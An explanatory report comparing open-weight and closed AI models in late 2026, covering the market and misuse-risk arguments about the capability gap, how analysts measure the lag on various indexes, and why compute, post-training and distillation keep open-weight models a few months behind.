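# Open-Weight AI Models Behind the Frontier: Market Share and Misuse Risk

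## Open-weight models and the two claims about the gap

An open-weight model is an AI model whose maker has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model is available only through services that its maker or a licensed partner controls. ChatGPT, for instance, runs on closed models from OpenAI. For several years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months, according to Mozilla's 2026 survey, *The State of Open Source AI*.

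People draw two conclusions from this gap. The first is that open-weight models will take most of the market, because a model slightly behind the best is cheaper and good enough for most customers. The second is that publishing the weights of a model behind the best is fairly safe, because the model gives criminals little that they could not already get. These conclusions rest on different premises, and either could be wrong while the other is right.

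### Weights, training and distillation

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of many layers of small, connected processing units. A weight is the strength of one connection, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries. Each weight is a number, and the largest models have trillions of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The finished weights hold almost everything that training achieved, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model for practical purposes.

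Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, engineers refine the model. They may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Much of a model's reasoning skill comes from post-training, as does its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Post-training can also improve a model considerably without new pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the firm's newest model as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3, and reports a rise from 56% to 61% on the firm's own test of long coding tasks.

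According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation is a cheaper way to gain some of the same abilities. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with only 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation helps models that are behind catch up, but it cannot by itself advance the best models because it needs an existing teacher. The teacher can be a closed model, since the student needs only its outputs, not its weights.

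### Paid access, hosting and licences

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Firms quote prices per million tokens and charge more for those a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Software usually reaches a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the firm's servers and get an answer back. The firm can watch this traffic, block requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, its leading public model, through its own products and through an API, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

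With open weights, this control passes to whoever holds a copy, though running the model is harder than getting a copy. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Customers without such hardware can use a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models for others and charges for use. Amazon hosts its own open-weight model, Ergo, on its cloud service Bedrock, and customers can also download the weights and run them on their own hardware, as Millward (2026) describes in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. The usual place to download weights is Hugging Face, an online library of more than 3 million models, which the chipmaker Nvidia bought in September 2026.

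Firms that publish weights often sell API access to the same models. Unlike OpenAI, they can be undercut on their own models, because any hosting provider can take the weights and sell access for less where the licence allows it.

Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the term properly covers more than weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but not rebuild it. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that sets the standard meaning of the term for software. None supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, has published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

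Licences vary too. DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, publishes its V4.1 Flash model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits commercial use with very few conditions. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which allows commercial use but requires organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. These terms may bind large companies, but they do much less to stop people who mean harm. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

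### The leading models of late 2026

| Model | Who trains it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open weights, November 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu (China) | Open weights, August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open weights, September 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | Open weights, December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (United States) | Closed |
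| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (United States) | Closed |
| Gemini 4 | Google (United States) | Closed |

The open-weight models in the table are large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has close to 3 trillion parameters. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, but DeepSeek (2026) uses a design that activates only 8 billion of them when the model reads a token and 16 billion when it writes one, which makes the model cheap to run. Developers sometimes publish a model's weights after it goes on sale. Moonshot AI sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before publishing its weights.

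The frontier is the best capability among publicly available models at a given date, excluding laboratories' unreleased models. There are two ways to measure how far a model is behind it. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date.

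"Developer" is an ambiguous word in this field. Bengio and colleagues mostly use it for firms that train models, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, while the trade press often uses it for programmers who build applications on someone else's model. The two have quite different interests, since one sells what the other buys, so they need separate names. Here, a model developer is a firm that trains models, and a software developer is a person who writes software with them.

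### The market claim

As an argument with numbered premises, the commercial conclusion runs as follows.

1. Most of the work that customers give to AI models needs less than the best model.
2. For that work, an open-weight model costs less than any closed model that would do it well enough.
3. Customers choose the cheapest model that is good enough.

Therefore open-weight models take most use.

People usually state the first two premises and leave the third unspoken. Many people in the industry support the first. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. The chief executive of the software firm DevRev told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on a benchmark of office tasks the firm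 had built. But these buyers and investors have a stake in cheap models, and DevRev tested the kind of task its own customers have, so this evidence is only suggestive about paid work as a whole.

Premise 2 depends on which models one compares. At list prices, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $16 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The same job costs 27 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the off-peak rates given in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026), a VentureBeat article on the launch, or twice that at peak times. But it costs $4 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in most published comparisons, because Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI charges the same rates for GPT-6.2 Sol, its closed model for everyday work. So a closed model developer can compete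 for routine work with a cheaper model of its own, and premise 2 fails wherever this succeeds. Prices per token are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a finished job, because one model may need far more tokens than another to complete it.

"Most use" has two meanings as well. Token share is the fraction of a service's text that a model or group of models processes, and spending share is the fraction of the money spent on it. The two can differ widely. Suppose a company generates 90 million tokens with V4.1 Flash off-peak for $54, and 10 million with GPT-6.2 Astra for $400. Counting output only, the open-weight model, V4.1 Flash, then has 90% of the tokens but about 12% of the spending. The market claim is much easier to defend for tokens than for spending.

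The rival view is that customers keep using frontier models for the work they value most, so the firms selling those models keep most of the revenue even if they lose most of the volume. After talking to buyers, Gillin concluded that companies are matching models to problems without giving up frontier models, which partly supports this view.

### The safety claim

The conclusion about misuse also needs more than its short form suggests.

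1. When a model developer publishes weights behind the frontier, closed models with stronger dangerous abilities are already available.
2. People who intend harm can get comparable help from those closed models, or from other existing tools.
3. The danger of a release is only the harm it adds to what people could already do.

Therefore weights released behind the frontier add little danger.

Premise 3 is the idea of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues describe as one way to judge open releases. Premise 1 is close to true by definition if "behind the frontier" means behind in every dangerous skill, but a model can be behind on average and level with the frontier in one skill. The argument depends most on Premise 2, which people leave out when they say simply that stronger models already exist. A stronger model doesn't help criminals if its owner has locked them out.

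Opponents argue that a weaker open-weight model may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, refuse requests and ban accounts, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is poor evidence of safety while models' abilities are rising quickly.

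Another argument for the safety of a gap is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. This argument does not depend on premise 2. It can work even if attackers have no access to closed models, provided that defenders have access and use the months well.

### Why one claim can hold without the other

A single figure for the gap, in months or in points, cannot be used to settle either the market claim or the safety claim, because the gap varies a great deal between kinds of task. The market claim depends on the gap on ordinary tasks and on what customers pay, while the safety claim depends on the gap on dangerous tasks and on what help attackers can already get.

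The gap between open-weight and closed models differs widely between two tests in the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work with an independently run leaderboard, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 73.3 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 76.4. On Amazon's own test of very long software tasks, the best open-weight model, Ergo, completes 20.5% and Fable 5.2 completes 72.6%. Amazon chose and ran this test, but it had no obvious reason to make its own model look so far behind. A customer with routine office work would hardly notice the gap on AutomationBench-AA. But an attacker who relied on open weights would be very aware of the gap on long tasks if breaking into a company's network is more like those tasks, with many steps that each depend on the last.

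A model developer can also widen the gap for attackers on purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI says the model rivals the top American models at coding, and that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If that cut survives further training by other people, the model will be near the frontier for customers but well behind it for attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, a longer lag than Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability. Amodei runs a competitor of the Chinese firms, and Axios observed that ten weeks later a Moonshot model was rivalling the leading American ones on key benchmarks.

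The reverse can happen too. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the firm had planned. By Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding such flaws. Two leading closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.8 and 83.6. GLM-5.3 remained behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. In Amazon's table, however, it scores 5.7 on a test of scientific computing tasks, where Fable 5.2 scores 70.2. The two comparisons do not match exactly, because part of the second difference comes from the closed models' progress since the summer. Still, someone who wanted only to find flaws in other people's software faced no gap in August, while a laboratory choosing a model for its research in December would face a very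 large one.

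## How far behind open-weight models are, and whether the gap is fixed

Analysts measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model first scored at least as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo scores 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo came out on 1 December.

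A model's lag also grows by a day every day. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Moonshot AI took 64 days to catch up, but a month later the best ability available in open weights was 93 days old. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 that day, which was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro and 45 above Ergo.

Small changes to the rule change the measured lag. Moonshot AI sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, and using that date would cut its lag at release to 52 days. The choice of closed model also matters, because an open-weight model usually falls between two of them in capability. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that measuring from the stronger model's release makes the lag too short, while measuring from the weaker model's release makes it too long. For Kimi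 K3, Moonshot AI's flagship of July 2026, the two methods gave 4.4 and 5.3 months on an index that Epoch AI maintains. Raschka's rule uses the stronger model when there is no exact match, so it tends to understate the lag.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years. Models reach the top of it, after which their scores no longer separate them, and testers often don't run new models on old benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a single capability score and each benchmark a single difficulty score.

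Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have nearly the same difficulty, about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

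Epoch AI's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict models' actual scores. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, test B lets the software place all three tests on the same scale. The fit also gives a range of plausible values for each model. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

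The formula also converts a gap in capability scores into expected results on specific tests, where the same gap can look huge or modest. If a closed model scores 150 and an open-weight model scores 142, the open-weight model should get about 33% on ARC-AGI, compared with 72% for the closed one. On WeirdML, it should get 43%, compared with 59%.

ECI assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, so an average lag on the index hides differences between kinds of task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the simplest statistical framework that could produce such a number.

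### Estimates for general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models released since January 2023. It measured how much later open-weight models reached each level of the index than closed models did. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch AI reports as about three. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

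Epoch AI changed its method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11.

Epoch AI's much-quoted average lag of four months counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is "not significantly better." Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and the open-weight model passes if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. A model that is probably still somewhat worse can therefore pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag in the same data rose to six months. The increase from the earlier estimate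 of three months to four does not show that the gap widened, because the method changed and the earlier estimate's interval easily includes four.

Mozilla reached a similar figure using data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, which means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Epoch AI's index would suggest a larger ratio. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length, so an eight-point gap would mean tasks about three times as long.

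Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning by asking models about 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. It also reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The furniture result is interesting because few developers are likely to have trained models for this task, but it covers only one narrow skill.

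The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged the model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI also used item response theory, fitted to 35 models' results on 15 benchmarks, in a simpler form with difficulties but no slopes. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most two months behind.

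Three open-weight models from 2026 have lag figures on both the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is separate from the index Raschka used, and a scale from CAISI or Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an analysis of 324 open-weight models, gives the Intelligence Index figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and one other model. CAISI (2026) supplied the other figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scaling01 calculated both figures for Kimi K3.

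| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the other scale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2.2 months | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 3.4 months | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI) |

So the choice of index changes the lag by a factor of roughly two to four, far more than any dispute about dates. scaling01 attributes the difference for Kimi K3 to the contents of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis sets the index's weights by hand, and agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. By this account, the index measures everyday usefulness fairly well but general capability poorly. That seems right, so someone asking about ordinary office and coding work has some reason to prefer the shorter lags.

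### Public and private tests

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, and each crossing counted as a lag of 4.3 months. The result was based on about 110 such crossings.

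One possible cause is contamination. If test questions and their answers get into the training data, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Another is tuning to the tests, where a developer trains on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark and keeps whichever version scores best. This can raise scores more than ability even if no questions leak. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected something like this in Kimi K3, because it had excellent benchmark scores but seemed brittle. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI. Epoch AI has no such stake, and it also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

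In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trails closed models by more on a non-public benchmark than on public ones, but how much more depends heavily on the closed model chosen for comparison. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 91.4% and 95.5%. Scores on GPQA are already near the maximum, so the gap would be small even if nobody had tuned for it. SWE-Bench Verified is a fairer public comparison because it also tests programming and its scores are further from the maximum. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 36 on PortBench, while it trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 and 19.

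The 17-benchmark comparison has the same problem. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so it can't distinguish a real weakness of open-weight models in reasoning from an effect of secrecy. Testers who want to protect private questions also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting providers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results, and it still found a large gap on PortBench. Some private tests are also less private for closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI's questions pass through closed developers' servers when their models take the test. If this raised closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which made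 the measured lag longer.

The comparison suggests that lags measured on public benchmarks are probably too short. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its four-month figure, which is based mostly on such benchmarks. The extra four months or so in the private figure should not be read as the amount by which Chinese developers have inflated their scores. The true lag on real work could be longer than even the private figure if developers train for the general style of benchmark tasks, public and private alike.

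### Fixed in months or fixed in points

Epoch AI's May figures make a convenient example. A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply that the frontier advances by two points a month. While the pace is steady,

score gap = pace of the frontier × lag

If the frontier doubled its pace to four points a month and open-weight models stayed exactly four months behind, the score gap would grow from 8 points to 16, even though open-weight models would also be improving twice as fast. If the score gap stayed at 8 points instead, the lag would shrink to two months. The gap can therefore stay fixed in both months and points only while the frontier moves at a constant pace.

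Progress at the frontier sped up once, after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before then and by 14 points a year afterwards. If open-weight models had stayed four months behind throughout, the score gap would have grown from 2 points to nearly 5. A constant gap of 7 points would instead have shortened the lag from 14 months to six.

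Neither pattern fits the record well. In July 2023, Meta's open-weight Llama 2-70B was almost 13 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scale. A year later, Llama 3.1-405B was only one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI called them level. Both dates fall in the slower period, so a change of pace cannot explain why the gap narrowed.

The figure of two points a month also needs correcting. The frontier gains 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, and at that rate an 8-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months. Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for ties. With the strict lag of six months, an 8-point gap implies 1.3 points a month, close to the long-run trend. Forecasts that combine the four-month lag with the 8-point gap will overstate how fast the frontier moves.

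A customer comparing two models today notices the difference in ability, which is closer to the score gap, while a security team preparing for a new capability cares how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier. If AI progress accelerates and that lag stays the same, customers will see open-weight models fall further behind in ability, and the security team will have the same number of months to deal with larger changes.

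### The saw-tooth between releases

The score gap changes from week to week, which an average doesn't show. It widens the day a new closed model takes the lead and narrows when a strong open-weight model is released. The table lists some of the releases that changed the gap in 2026, using scores Epoch AI published in September.

| Date in 2026 | New model | Leading pair after the release | Gap in ECI points |
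|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (open) | GPT-5.2 Pro and Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (open) | GPT-5.4 Pro and GLM-5.1 | 7.7 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (open) | GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 7.6 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6 | 11.5 |
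| 16 July | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5.2 |

In April, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 narrowed the gap by more than 2.5 points and Kimi K2.6 narrowed it slightly further, but GPT-5.5 Pro reversed both gains three days later. The gap was about twice as large in early July as at the end of the month. Each model's score is uncertain by two or three points either way, so the smaller changes mean little, but the July drop is too large to dismiss.

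The gap on the Intelligence Index swung even more sharply in the autumn. It reached 12 points after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships in September and October while Chinese developers were fairly quiet. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) recounts how Chinese commentators began to ask whether their country's models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Willison noted that no model with open or promised weights had come so close to the top before. By 4 December, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so the October and December figures may not be strictly comparable. Still, the score gap roughly quadrupled in six weeks while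 the lag on the sister index went from 64 days to 93, so the two measures can behave very differently.

Models also hold the top ECI score for less time than they used to. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Because closed models replace each other at the top this often, any single measurement of the score gap quickly goes out of date.

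### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Look-back methods measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and its estimated ECI score is about 161. The public could first use a model of that level on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

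Ergo's 175-day lag starts from that June date. Counting from April would add two months, and counting from February would add three and a half, for a total of about nine months. The February date is uncertain because the version staff had then may not have been the one Anthropic later tested. Developers of open-weight models also hold models back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but their known delays are about two weeks. Including private models on both sides would therefore probably lengthen the lag.

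The public frontier is the relevant one for customers, because they cannot buy unreleased models, but the date a developer first had a model internally matters more when asking how long ago a dangerous ability first existed anywhere.

Unreleased models also matter when asking how long open-weight models will take to reach today's best closed model, which can only be forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and forecast that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. A separate trend for Moonshot AI alone pointed to December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview launched. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are about equal, as scaling01 estimated, both forecasts were too late by that measure. The date may yet be later on ECI,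 since Kimi K3 was further behind on it than on the Artificial Analysis indexes.

### How far "fixed" is justified

The sources show the gap changing over time, but in opposite directions. yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Intelligence Index fell from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests.

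Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using a single trend line to measure the gap. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and compare models within each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Each era begins when a closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, and others then work out how it was done. By their measure, the time open-weight models need to catch up has halved with each era. This fits the saw-tooth pattern well, but they measure from the first closed model of an era, and the frontier has moved on by the time an open-weight model matches it. Catching up with that first model twice as fast therefore does not halve the distance to the current leader. Three eras, with models and benchmarks that the analysts chose by judgement, are also weak evidence that the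 catch-up time will keep halving.

Mozilla's fit also implies that the gap is not fixed. In its data, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and such extrapolations are fragile. When scaling01 extended the trends for Chinese and American models, the lines crossed in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never crossed on ECI.

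The longest record is of a slightly different gap, between Chinese models, both open and closed, and American ones. Epoch AI found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag persisted but was not constant, ranging from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models have trailed the public frontier on general ability almost continuously since 2023. In 2026 the lag was usually between two and eight months, depending on the index and the model. The evidence does not justify planning around a fixed gap of four months, or eight points. The averages have been stable partly because new open-weight releases kept arriving before the leading closed models could pull far ahead, and the measurements don't guarantee that such releases will continue.

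## What keeps open-weight models close behind, and what could widen the gap

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than their closed rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) had expected a wider gap between open and closed models, despite working on open models at the research institute Ai2. Lambert suspects the gap is narrower because of how capability grows with compute.

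### How a tenfold disadvantage becomes a few months

Capability on Epoch AI's index rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Better algorithms, data and chips have the same effect as more compute, and researchers combine all of these into one quantity, effective compute. Suppose that two developers' effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, and that the follower always has k times less than the leader. The follower then reaches each level of capability after the same delay:

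lag in years = log k / log G

If, for illustration, G and k are both 10, the follower is a year behind. If distillation or copied methods cut its disadvantage to a factor of three, the lag falls to just under six months. The lag can stay the same for years while both sides improve quickly. Doubling the follower's disadvantage adds less than four months, which is why a huge difference in spending has a modest effect.

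The lag stays stable only while both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's grew tenfold a year and the follower's eightfold, the lag would lengthen by a little over a month every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more extreme case, in which both developers benefit from better algorithms and hardware but only the leader increases its spending each year. It proves that the two scores eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, they converge only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI's index rises faster than that, so the leader's advantage on it would keep growing. On an ordinary capped benchmark, the follower could therefore appear to be catching up while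 its lag was getting longer.

In practice, the followers have raised their budgets too. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has widened, though not dramatically, and guesses that the ratio of leaders' to followers' total compute budgets has hardly changed. A steady ratio would explain a fairly stable lag, but Epoch AI has little data on total budgets.

### Cheaper training and borrowed methods

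Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, its first well-known reasoning model, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. Z.ai has since claimed that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

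These savings let a follower pass last year's frontier on a modest budget. They don't close the gap by themselves, because the leader can use the same improvements to build a stronger model.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that training a frontier model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. Reaching the previous frontier by post-training and distillation on an existing open-weight model costs roughly a fortieth of that, and Matsuoka expects that cost to fall towards $5 million by 2030. These are scenario figures, and they exclude the cost of training the original open-weight model.

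Followers also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI launched o1, several rivals built reasoning models within months. Knowing that an approach works also helps, because a rival can concentrate on rebuilding it. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

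Ideas also travel in the other direction. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral in France, but the large laboratories also recruit heavily from universities. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories have one real advantage here, because they build openly on each other's work. Copying clearly happens, and quickly, but the evidence comes from case studies, and nobody has measured how many months it saves. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

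### Post-training on a published base

A developer can skip the most expensive stage of training if a good base model already exists. According to people who follow the Chinese laboratories, cited in aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier, and other Chinese laboratories close the remaining gap through post-training. Developers can also reuse their own base models. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

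Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap is shrinking because much of the progress now comes after a model is released, through further training and more computing time per answer. This favours a trailing developer that already has a decent base model, because it can respond to a new closed model without months of pre-training.

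There is good evidence that developers use distilled data to improve their models, since they describe doing so themselves, but their accounts don't show how much of the improvement depended on it. The practice also means that several laboratories may depend on a single one. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, laboratories that build on its models would have to find another base or pay to train their own.

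### Distillation

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up, because only followers have a stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Savings on one test are therefore a poor guide to overall savings. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size using a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, which is probably less than followers' tenfold compute disadvantage.

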